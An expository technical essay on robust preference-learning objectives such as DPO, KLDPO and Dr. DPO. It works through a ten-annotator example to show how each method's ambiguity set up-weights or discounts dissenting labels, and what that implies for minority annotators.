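# What worst-case objectives in preference learning assume about the people who give feedback

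## What is an ambiguity set, and where do people enter it?

Preference learning trains AI systems on people's choices between answers. A language model trained only to predict text can continue a prompt in many ways, some helpful and some not. Most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers pay people, called annotators, to make thousands of these choices. The developers then adjust the model until it tends to produce the kind of answer the annotators picked.

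Annotators often disagree, some make mistakes, and they are few compared with the people who will use the finished system. "Robust" training methods therefore allow for the possibility that the collected choices are wrong or unrepresentative. A robust method starts from a set of possibilities, such as different versions of the data, called the ambiguity set. It then trains the model to do as well as it can in the worst of them. Whoever chooses what goes into this set makes assumptions about the annotators, especially those who disagreed with the rest.

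### How comparisons train a model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label recording which answer an annotator preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for which about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. OpenAI then split every ranking into pairs. Two contractors agreed on a pair 72.6% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's early data. Newer collections can be much broader. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, with three to five judging each pair.

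To learn from the labels, developers need a rule that connects them to some measure of quality. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, its reward, and assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

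Equal rewards give a probability of 0.50, and a difference of about 2.2 gives 0.90. The formula has no term for the annotator, so it assumes that everyone who supplies labels shares one preference mechanism, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When two people disagree, the model treats their labels as random draws from the same distribution.

Developers can use the rule in two ways. The older way is to train a reward model, a network that outputs $r(x,y)$, so that it makes the observed labels as probable as possible, and then to train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce high-reward answers without drifting far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a known solution: the best language model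 $\pi$ for a given reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt alone. It cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, which leaves a loss that involves only the language model and its reference. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

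$$\ell(\theta; x, y_w, y_l) = \log\big(1 + e^{-m_\theta}\big), \qquad m_\theta = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $m_\theta$ is the difference between the two answers' rewards. The loss is therefore $-\log \sigma(m_\theta)$, the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the observed label. The loss is small when the model has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one and large when it has done the opposite.

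### Ten annotators and the average loss

Suppose ten annotators compare answers A and B to the same prompt. Nine prefer A and one prefers B. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(\theta; z_i)$, in which each of the $n$ preference pairs $z_i$ counts equally. If $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to a preference for A, the average loss on these ten labels is

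$$-0.9 \log p - 0.1 \log(1-p),$$

and its minimum lies at $p = 0.90$. The fitted probability simply copies the vote.

At that point the tenth label accounts for about 71% of the total loss, because the model assigns it such a low probability. It also pulls on the parameters nine times as hard as any single label for A, which is enough to balance the nine. So even in ordinary training a badly fitted label has a strong pull, although the average loss gives every label the same weight in the sum.

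The 0.90 is a prediction about annotators, not the probability that the model will write A. With $\beta = 0.1$, an exact fit requires DPO to multiply the odds of A against B by $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion, relative to the reference model. A nine-to-one split among annotators can therefore lead the model to write A rather than B almost every time.

Ten labels on one pair are also rare. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, although taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with their own judgments from 72% to 77%. *ResponseRank* (2025) starts from a dataset with four labels per pair and keeps one at random, to imitate how labels are typically collected. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead uses the share of annotators who prefer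 an answer as a "soft" label. When each pair has only one label, the tenth person's choice is recorded without the other nine, and the model can recover a share like 0.90 only by pooling many similar comparisons.

### The robust objective and its parts

The average loss is appropriate if the people and prompts the system will meet resemble those in the data. Distributionally robust optimisation drops that assumption. The idea is older than machine learning: Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to a 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In preference learning the general robust objective reads

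$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big], \qquad \mathcal{U} = \{Q : D(Q, \hat P) \le \rho\}.$$

Here $\hat P$ is the nominal distribution (usually the collected data), $D$ measures the distance between distributions, and $\rho$ is the radius. The ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution within that radius of $\hat P$. Researchers often describe the inner maximisation as an adversary who picks the worst distribution in the set for the current model.

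In the example of the ten annotators, suppose the true share of people who prefer B can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. As long as the model favours A, the worst case is 0.2, so the robust objective fits $p = 0.80$ instead of 0.90. If the range extends to 0.5, the fitted probability falls to 0.50 and the model learns no preference between the two answers. With a radius of zero, the set contains only the observed share, and the objective is the average loss again.

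Somebody chooses each part of the set. Even the centre, which seems the least like a choice because it is "just the data", may reflect filtering that removed dissent before training. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues kept only the three labels on each pair that agreed best, and discarded the pair if even those three were far apart. Their reason was that the task was too subjective or that the annotators had overlooked something. These are quite different explanations of why people disagree, but the filter treats both cases the same way. An ambiguity set built around the filtered data therefore starts from a population with less disagreement than the annotators expressed.

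The distance determines which departures from the data count as small. Some distances only allow existing examples to be reweighted, while others allow new ones. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the protection depends on the whole set, not only on its radius. Kuhn and colleagues describe the standard case, in which the radius can shrink towards zero as data accumulate and come to resemble the true distribution. That reasoning works for sampling error, but it fails if the worry is about people who were never recruited, because a million more labels from the same contractors would not make the data represent those people any better.

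Methods also differ in what they let the adversary change. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, let the whole joint distribution of prompt, answers and label vary. Other methods aim to be narrower. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) targets shifts in prompts, but its robust DPO objective takes the worst case over distributions of whole triples (prompt, preferred answer, rejected answer), so it can also put more weight on dissenting labels. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) addresses changes in the mixture of answers. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, hold the prompt and candidate answers fixed and let only the ranking vary, on the grounds that annotators are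 inconsistent and some answers are nearly tied.

Group-robust DPO, from *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh et al., 2024), requires the designer to specify which group each preference pair belongs to. The adversary can then shift weight between the groups but cannot change the preferences recorded for any group. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines several of these options. It uses separate radii for group weights, prompts and labels, and leaves the answer pairs as they are in the dataset. On the ten-annotator pair, a label radius of 0.1 in *TPO* gives the range from 0 to 0.2 used above. If the label radius is zero, the nine-to-one split on that pair stays the same however large the prompt radius is.

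The adversary can also change the rewards instead of the data. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) consider cases where a reward model's estimate of an answer's quality is uncertain. The adversary picks a lower value, with a penalty that grows with the distance from the original estimate. They show that several common ways of combining reward models are special cases of this rule, so choosing among them means choosing an assumption about the uncertainty. It is harder to see how annotators affect this kind of ambiguity set, because their disagreements enter it through the reward model.

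### Four accounts of the tenth annotator

The label does not show why the tenth person chose B. There are at least four possible explanations, and they call for different treatment.

The tenth person may have chosen B by mistake because they were tired, hurried, or misled by a confident tone. In that case, the share of people who would prefer A on careful reflection is nearer to 1 than to 0.90. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that when ten participants repeated comparisons after three days, they chose the same side in 68% of 75 cases. If each person has a usual side and departs from it at random, they do so about one time in five, and ten people who all usually prefer A would produce at least one label for B about nine times in ten. The sample is tiny and the comparisons may have been unusually close, but ordinary inconsistency is clearly enough to explain a single label for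 B. Larger estimates of error deserve more suspicion. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 125,334 of the 321,600 samples (38.97%) in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset, as noisy. Those samples are errors only if the comparisons had correct answers, and the same paper acknowledges that preference data rest on subjective evaluation.

The tenth person may instead have been malicious and picked B to steer the model. The target again lies near 1, but an attacker can choose the comparisons where a false label does most harm, whereas slips occur more or less at random. Everything else the attacker labelled also becomes suspect. Statisticians have models for both slips and attacks. Kuhn and colleagues describe one in which the data are a mixture of the true distribution and an arbitrary contaminating one, and harsher ones in which the replaced points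 may depend on the data.

A third explanation is that the tenth person belongs to a small group with a different preference and would choose B again tomorrow. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on research arguing that disagreement can reflect ambiguity or a plurality of values as well as measurement error. If this explanation is right, 0.90 is the wrong prediction for every annotator, because the right one is close to 1 for nine of them and close to 0 for the tenth. Deciding what the model should do for each of them is then no longer an estimation problem.

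On the last account, the tenth person may represent many others who were never asked. Even if the ten were a random sample, one dissent would give a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 44% for the share of the population that prefers B. Annotators are seldom a random sample. For example, OpenAI picked its InstructGPT contractors by a screening test, and more than 96% of the dataset was in English. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists selection bias, drift over time and differences between annotators among the reasons preferences in deployment may differ from those in training.

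Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels express no preference at all, because the annotator had none but was required to answer. They also point out that two annotators may read "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive, and so give sincere answers to different questions. Both possibilities could be added to the list, and they affect the nine as much as the tenth. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

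Any method that fits a probability to this pair in effect chooses a weight for the tenth label, even if the matter is unsettled. If each label for A has a weight of 1 and the label for B has a weight of $w$, the fitted probability of A is $9/(9+w)$. Ignoring the tenth label ($w = 0$) gives 1, which is appropriate if the label is a mistake or an attack. The robust objective that fitted 0.80 corresponds to $w = 2.25$, as if people like the tenth annotator were more than twice as common as the data suggest.

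A robust method builds in an assumption about annotators, even if its designers say they assume nothing and only want some insurance. That can be a fair description of their motives, and the stated motives are often mixed. Xu and colleagues open with diverse preferences, noisy feedback and a changed population of users, and then offer one objective. Jian and Yang put noise and real differences of preference under the same label radius. But insurance covers some losses and not others, and the trained model is the same as it would be if one particular account of the annotators were true, whether or not anyone wrote that account down. We can't always tell from the objective which account that is, because a mistake and an attack can lead to the same $w$. The average loss also depends on an assumption, because $w = 1$ is right if the ten annotators represent, in fair proportion, everyone the model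 will serve.

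## Is a label that the model fits badly treated as an error or as a neglected view?

A robust method can raise the weight of the tenth annotator's label above 1, as in the example that fitted 0.80, or lower it towards zero. Which direction makes sense depends on when the mismatch between the data and the world arose. If the labels are sound but the finished model will serve a different mix of people, the method should give more weight to the labels that fit badly, because people like those who gave them may be more common in that mix than in the data. If some of the labels were wrong from the start, it should give the badly fitted ones less weight, because they are more likely to be errors.

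### Trouble after training and trouble before it

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, draw this distinction for statistics in general. They describe the two approaches as games between a statistician and "nature" that differ in who moves first. In distributionally robust optimisation, the statistician sees clean data and chooses the parameters, and nature then picks the environment in which they have to work. The statistician must prepare for the worst environment in the set, which gives the min-max problem of the previous section.

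In robust statistics, the older study of outliers and measurement errors, nature moves first by corrupting the data. The statistician sees the corrupted sample and tries to undo the damage. Blanchet and colleagues write this as a min-min problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \min_{Q \in \mathcal{R}(\hat P)} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big].$$

In *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) call $\mathcal{R}(\hat P)$ a rectification set. It contains the distributions that the data might have had before the corruption, and the learner picks whichever of them the model fits best. They call this strategy optimistic, but it can still be a sensible response to an attacker, because the attacker corrupts the data before the learner chooses. They add that the attacker does not know which model the learner will select.

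A simple case shows what the inner minimisation does. To estimate the centre $\theta$ of some numbers $\xi_i$, one can minimise the weighted sum $\sum_i \omega_i(\theta - \xi_i)^2$. With equal weights, the estimate is the mean. Blanchet and colleagues report a result by Jiang and Xie, who let the learner choose the weights as well, subject to $\sum_i 1/\omega_i = n^2$. The best weights are then inversely proportional to each point's distance from $\theta$, and the estimate is the median. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0, the ten annotators have a mean of 0.9 and a median of 1, and the median would be the same whatever the tenth annotator chose.

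That is the right result if the tenth label is an error. The theory behind such estimators relies on a condition called resilience, which means that removing any small fraction of the clean data should barely change the answer. Many populations satisfy it, including normally distributed ones. A population with a real minority satisfies it only loosely, since removing the tenth annotator moves the share for A from 0.90 to 1. An estimator that is accurate to within the effect of deleting a tenth of the data can therefore miss the whole minority and still satisfy its guarantee.

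Preference data can contain both errors and neglected views, and the min-max and min-min problems would change the same label in opposite ways. Blanchet and colleagues point to mixed approaches that handle outliers within a min-max problem, but these need extra information about the contamination to shrink the set. Without it, choosing between min-max and min-min means guessing whether most badly fitted labels are errors or neglected views.

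### One identity, two signs

Two variants of DPO show how easily this choice can go unnoticed. Both are presented as distributionally robust, and both measure distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \hat P) = \sum_z Q(z) \log \frac{Q(z)}{\hat P(z)}$, which is zero when $Q$ and $\hat P$ are equal and grows as $Q$ moves weight away from where $\hat P$ puts it.

Both variants rest on the same mathematical identity. Take any score $f$ for a preference pair, and look for the distribution that makes the average score as high as possible, with a penalty of strength $T$ for leaving the data:

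$$\max_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[f] - T\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \hat P) \big\} = T \log \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[e^{f/T}\big], \qquad Q(z) \propto \hat P(z)\, e^{f(z)/T}.$$

The maximising distribution shifts weight towards pairs with high scores, and the temperature $T$ controls how strongly. A low temperature concentrates the weight on a few pairs, while a very high one leaves the weights nearly equal, so the objective is close to the average loss. A fixed radius gives the same kind of weights, with a temperature that depends on the radius and the current model.

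Xu and colleagues use the loss as the score. Their KLDPO objective is the min-max problem of the previous section with KL divergence as the distance. Their algorithm weights each pair in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\tau$ is the temperature, so pairs that the model fits worse get more weight. This suits their main concern, that preferences may change after training. In their example, a user asks for help with stress at work. The training population prefers a sympathetic reply and later users prefer practical advice, so a model that has learned only the majority's taste serves the later users badly.

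The other variant is Dr. DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. They use the log-likelihood $h = \log \sigma(m_\theta)$, the negative of the DPO loss, as the score. Maximising its average over the set gives the training loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[e^{h/\beta'}\big].$$

The temperature here is $\beta'$, which is separate from the $\beta$ of ordinary DPO. Since $h = -\ell$, each pair has a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell/\beta'}$ and loses weight as the model fits it worse. Minimising this loss is the same as solving

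$$\min_\theta \; \min_Q \; \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] + \beta'\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \hat P) \big\}.$$

Dr. DPO is therefore a min-min method. In Blanchet and colleagues' terms it belongs to robust statistics, even though its name and derivation come from distributionally robust optimisation.

### A worst case that lowers the loss

Wu and colleagues describe Dr. DPO as optimising against "worst-case pairwise scenarios", but in their own example it lowers the loss by favouring the pair that the model fits well. The example has one correctly labelled pair with a log-likelihood of −0.1 and one flipped pair with −1.0. At $\beta' = 0.1$, the pairs get weights of about 2.0 and 0.0, and the total loss (the negative log-likelihood) falls from 1.1 to 0.2. They call this reweighting a worst-case distribution, but an adversary with the same temperature would have put nearly all the weight on the flipped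 pair and raised the loss to about 2.0.

The same sign matters for their theoretical guarantee. They present the Dr. DPO loss as an upper bound on the loss under an "ideal" distribution that ranks every pair correctly, apart from a term that shrinks as the data grow. But the proof bounds the expected log-likelihood from above, and the loss is the negative of the log-likelihood, so the result is a lower bound on the loss, up to a constant. Training lowers that bound, which gives no assurance about the loss itself.

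They argue that ordinary DPO is already robust to poor-quality text in the reference model because it optimises over distributions near that model. But DPO seeks the distribution with the highest reward, which is again a best case.

Dr. DPO's stated purpose is to reduce the influence of incorrect pairs, and its weights do so. An appendix to the paper notes that the quantity to maximise is traditionally a loss but varies between applications. However, someone who wants to protect people whose views are rare in the data could reasonably choose Dr. DPO because it promises robustness to the worst case, and would get a method that gives less weight to those people's labels.

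Later researchers have often missed this difference. Xu and colleagues name Dr. DPO as the work closest to their KLDPO and say that it is meant to handle noise rather than a shift in preferences, but they do not mention that it weights the data in the opposite direction. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gives both methods the same formula, a maximum of the DPO loss over distributions near the data, and describes KLDPO as an extension of Dr. DPO. The paper's own method is a true worst case, because it moves the probability of each label towards the answer that the model currently ranks lower.

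*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes the Dr. DPO weights as favouring pairs that the model already fits, and calls the resulting updates conservative. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives the clearest contrast between Dr. DPO and KLDPO, which it uses as baselines. An appendix notes that Dr. DPO lowers the weight of high-loss pairs and KLDPO raises it. The paper also warns that a high loss can come from a correct label on a difficult comparison.

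That warning applies to both Dr. DPO and KLDPO, because each compares a pair's loss with the losses of unrelated pairs. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.10 to the labels for an easy comparison, a near-tie and a dissenting choice. At a temperature of 1, Dr. DPO weights them in the ratio 0.95 to 0.50 to 0.10, and KLDPO in the ratio of about 1.05 to 2 to 10. Compared with the easy comparison, the near-tie gets about half the weight under Dr. DPO, even if its label is sound, and about twice the weight under KLDPO, even if the annotator had nothing useful to say about it.

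### The ten annotators under both methods

The effect on the ten annotators follows from a short calculation. Let $q$ be the share of labels for A, which is 0.9 here, and let $p$ again be the model's probability for A, so that the two kinds of label have losses $-\log p$ and $-\log(1-p)$. With a fixed temperature, KLDPO minimises

$$\tau \log\Big[ q\,p^{-1/\tau} + (1-q)(1-p)^{-1/\tau} \Big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q\,p^{-(1+\tau)/\tau} = (1-q)(1-p)^{-(1+\tau)/\tau}$, and therefore

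$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{\tau/(1+\tau)}.$$

The exponent is always below 1, so KLDPO pulls the odds towards even. With $\tau = 1$ the exponent is one half, so the odds of nine to one become three to one, and the fitted probability is 0.75.

Dr. DPO maximises $q\,p^{1/\beta'} + (1-q)(1-p)^{1/\beta'}$. When $\beta'$ is greater than 1, the same steps give

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{\beta'/(\beta'-1)}.$$

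This exponent is always above 1, so Dr. DPO's fitted probability overstates the majority's share. With $\beta' = 2$, the odds become 81 to one and the fitted probability is about 0.988. With $\beta' = 1$, the default that Wu and colleagues recommend, the objective is $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$, which increases until $p$ reaches 1, whatever the size of the majority.

The weight $w$ of the tenth label relative to each of the other nine shows how differently the methods treat the annotator who gave it. The last column shows the same calculation for a vote of six to four.

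| Objective | Weight $w$ of the tenth label | Fitted probability of A, nine to one | Fitted probability of A, six to four |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, $\tau = 1$ | 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Average loss | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 2$ | 1/9 | 0.988 | 0.69 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

KLDPO trains the model as if a quarter of people chose B, while Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 2$ trains it as if about one in 82 did. Yet the two reweighted populations are similarly far from the data, with KL divergences of 0.092 and 0.066. A reader who knew only the type of distance and the radius could not tell whether the method protects the tenth annotator or discards their label.

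The gradients during training explain the result. When the model gives A a probability of 0.90, the label for B has nine times the gradient of a single label for A under the average loss. KLDPO with $\tau = 1$ multiplies this ratio by another nine, to 81, so the label for B outweighs the nine labels for A and the probability falls. Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 1$ makes the gradients equal in size, so the nine labels for A outweigh the one for B and the probability rises. The worse the model fits the label for B, the less relative weight Dr. DPO gives it.

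The difference would hardly show in the finished model's answers on the nine-to-one pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, even KLDPO's fit of 0.75 multiplies the odds of writing A by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. The difference is easier to see on the six-to-four vote. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, a model trained to an exact fit on that vote writes B about 11.6% of the time under KLDPO, about 1.7% under the average loss, and about 0.03% under Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 2$.

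These figures assume that training runs until the fit is exact, which is rarely true in practice. The 0.75 also requires the software to hold KLDPO's weights constant while it computes each gradient. If the gradient also passes through the weights, the fitted probability drops to about 0.68. The temperature can matter more than these details. Xu and colleagues used values as low as 0.005 for their larger models. At that temperature the formula gives 0.503, so the nine labels for A would barely raise the fitted probability above 0.5. Wu and colleagues found in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* that low KLDPO temperatures harmed the ranking of answers even when every label was clean, because the training concentrated too heavily on high-loss pairs.

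Dr. DPO has a different problem at low temperatures, such as $\beta' = 0.5$, which Wu and colleagues give as an example of a conservative setting. At this setting, the objective on the ten labels has two resting points, one at each end of the scale. A model that starts above 0.10 moves towards 1, but one that starts below 0.10 moves towards 0, which matches the single dissenter's label. DPO training normally starts at 0.50, so the majority should win on an isolated pair. In a real dataset, though, training on similar comparisons may already have shifted the model's prediction for this pair. Best-case reweighting gives more weight to labels that fit the model's current predictions, and those predictions can depend on the order of the training data.

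### What random label flips can show

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on deliberately corrupted data. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on the Anthropic HH dataset, which has about 170,000 labelled dialogues. They then swapped the preferred and rejected answers at random, with a probability between 10% and 40%, and ran one round of preference training. Finally, they measured how often the trained model gave a higher implied reward to the preferred answer in the test data.

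| Share of training labels flipped | DPO accuracy (%) | Dr. DPO accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.63 | 66.22 |
| 10% | 62.27 | 65.38 |
| 20% | 61.28 | 64.19 |
| 30% | 58.54 | 62.65 |
| 40% | 55.23 | 58.83 |

Dr. DPO was more accurate at every level of label flipping, and it also beat three other variants of DPO designed to handle noisy labels or avoid overfitting. This is decent evidence that its weights help against random errors. But most of the advantage was there before the researchers flipped any labels, since the gap was 2.6 percentage points with the original labels and 3.6 with 40% flipped. They infer that the original dataset must already contain wrong labels. That is plausible, but a method that discounts hard comparisons or unusual tastes might also do better on this test, because the test labels mostly come from the same majority.

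A second measure, in which GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, is harder to interpret. When 40% of the labels were flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 54.36% to 49.00%, as expected, but Dr. DPO's rose from 56.67% to 61.65%. Flipping labels should not make them more informative, so this win rate probably reflects something besides how well the model recovered people's preferences.

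Randomly flipping labels cannot show how Dr. DPO treats a real minority, because every flipped label is an error by design. Suppose everyone prefers A and the experimenter flips one label in ten. The model is trained on nine labels for A and one for B, and the correct probability for A is 1. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes and one person in ten sincerely prefers B. The labels are the same, but the correct probability is 0.90. Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 1$ fits 1 in both cases, and the flip experiment tests only the first, where 1 is correct.

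Real dissent also follows a pattern, whereas random flips are equally likely on any topic. A minority with its own values may agree with everyone about cooking but consistently disagree about religion, so its dissenting labels form a large share of the data on a few topics. Random flips also don't represent annotators who have no preference. *PLC-DPO* (2026) notes that methods of this kind mostly treat a pair as either clean or flipped and make little allowance for pairs that carry no information about preference.

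Accuracy would not show the difference even if the data contained a known minority. It depends only on which answer has the higher reward, and every method in the first table, at the settings shown, ranks A above B. If the test population has the same nine-to-one split, all of them score 90%, because they are right about everyone except the people who prefer B. The methods do differ in their loss for each group. For people who prefer B, the loss is 1.39 under KLDPO with $\tau = 1$, 2.30 under the average loss and 4.41 under Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 2$. For people who prefer A, the corresponding losses are 0.29, 0.11 and 0.01. To test the treatment of a minority, an experimenter would need to know who belongs to it and report results for its members separately.

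Best-case reweighting has a stronger justification in the setting that Wang and colleagues studied. They had a model answer mostly mathematical test questions many times and treated its most common answer to each as the correct label. Such a label can be wrong because the sample of answers was unlucky, or because the model usually gets the question wrong. Taking more samples reduces the first kind of error but makes the second more certain. They conclude that a wrong majority generally can't be identified without outside supervision, and they aim only to limit the damage from unlucky samples.

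One version of Dr. DPO reweights each question separately. It favours pairs that the model fits well, and does so most strongly on questions where the votes are most divided. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. Divided votes on a mathematical question are a sign of unreliable labels, because the question has one right answer. On a question about values, divided votes may accurately reflect people's views, and the same rule would then suppress dissent most strongly where people really disagree.

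## Which dissenting or missing people can each kind of set represent?

A method can give more weight to dissent only if its ambiguity set includes that dissent. Some distances let the adversary change only how much each recorded label counts, while others also allow labels or prompts that no annotator produced. The algorithm that researchers run often covers only part of the set in their formula, so a reader has to check both.

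### Reweighting the labels people gave

Suppose all ten annotators had preferred A. The KL divergence of a population $Q$ from the data contains the ratio $Q(z)/\hat P(z)$, which becomes infinite as soon as $Q$ includes a label that the data lack. A KL set with a finite radius therefore leaves out every population in which somebody prefers B. The same holds for the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(Q \,\|\, \hat P) = \sum_z \hat P(z)\left(\frac{Q(z)}{\hat P(z)} - 1\right)^2,$$

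and a larger radius doesn't help in either case.

When a pair has only one label, the data lacks the opposite choice on that pair, but the adversary can still give more weight to similar comparisons where other people chose differently. A view is not represented at all if nobody expressed it on a comparison similar enough for the model to generalise from.

KL and chi-squared sets can represent people who are present in the data but rare, and the radius determines how rare. If a group supplied a share $\alpha$ of the labels, no label can be more than $1/\alpha$ times as common within the group as in the whole dataset. The group's own distribution therefore lies within a KL divergence of $\log(1/\alpha)$ from the data, which is about 2.3 for a group of 10% and 4.6 for a group of 1%. A set with that radius contains a population made up of nobody else. Smaller changes in the group's share need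 a smaller radius:

| Group's share of the data | Its share of future users | KL radius needed | Chi-squared radius needed | Total-variation radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.51 | 1.78 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 100% | 2.30 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 100% | 4.61 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 0% | 10% | infinite | infinite | 0.10 |

These figures assume that the group's labels never coincide with anyone else's. If they sometimes do, a smaller radius is enough.

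Choosing a KL radius of 2.3 therefore means assuming that any group behind at least a tenth of the labels might turn out to be the entire user base. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues cite a result that the worst case drops all but the highest-loss labels once the radius reaches $\log(1/\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the share of labels it keeps. For the original ten annotators and a model that favours A, $\kappa$ is 0.1, so a radius of 2.3 drops the nine labels for A. Switching to B doesn't help, because the worst case would then drop the tenth label instead. The best the model can do is fit 0.50, so fully protecting a group of 10% means learning no preference on this pair. A radius of 0.51 already has that effect.

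In a large dataset, a single radius limits the adversary's total change across all the pairs, so most pairs will change less than this. But within that limit the adversary can change any labels, regardless of who gave them. A set that contains the 10% group also contains the worst-fitted tenth of all labels, which could be scattered mistakes by hundreds of annotators. Methods that name the groups in advance avoid this problem, but they require someone to identify those groups first.

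Xu and colleagues do not choose a radius in their experiments. For KLDPO, which gives more weight to pairs with higher loss, they tune the temperature $\tau$, so the implied radius depends on the data and the current model. On the ten-annotator pair, $\tau = 1$ corresponds to a radius of 0.09. Their lowest setting, $\tau = 0.005$, corresponds to about 0.50, as if nearly half of people agreed with the tenth annotator. Someone who picks $\tau$ by its benchmark score also picks how much dissent to assume, probably without calculating it.

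Their software also computes the weights separately for each batch of training examples. Their larger runs use 128 pairs per batch, so a group that supplied 1% of the data is absent from about 28% of batches, and no weighting can represent it in those batches.

### The radius as a minimum group size

Choosing a radius by the smallest group it should protect is an older idea than DPO. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services such as speech recognisers that learn from their own users. Members of a minority that gets poor results tend to leave, so the minority supplies less data and the next version of the service works even less well for those who remain. The company often does not know who belongs to the minority, so it cannot measure the problem directly.

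Hashimoto and colleagues showed that it does not need to know. If every group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, a chi-squared set of radius

$$\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right)^2$$

guarantees that no group's average loss exceeds the worst-case loss over the set. For a group of 10% the rule gives 81. A radius of 9 is in fact enough, because the ratio $Q/\hat P$ for the group averages 1 over the data and never exceeds $1/\alpha$, which keeps the divergence at or below $1/\alpha - 1$. Anyone who follows the original rule therefore guards against much more than the loss of the other 90%.

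Their algorithm ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold and weights the others by how far their loss exceeds it. In one simulation, users in two groups of equal size left in proportion to the error rate. Ordinary training usually began to fail one group after about 300 rounds, while the robust version kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

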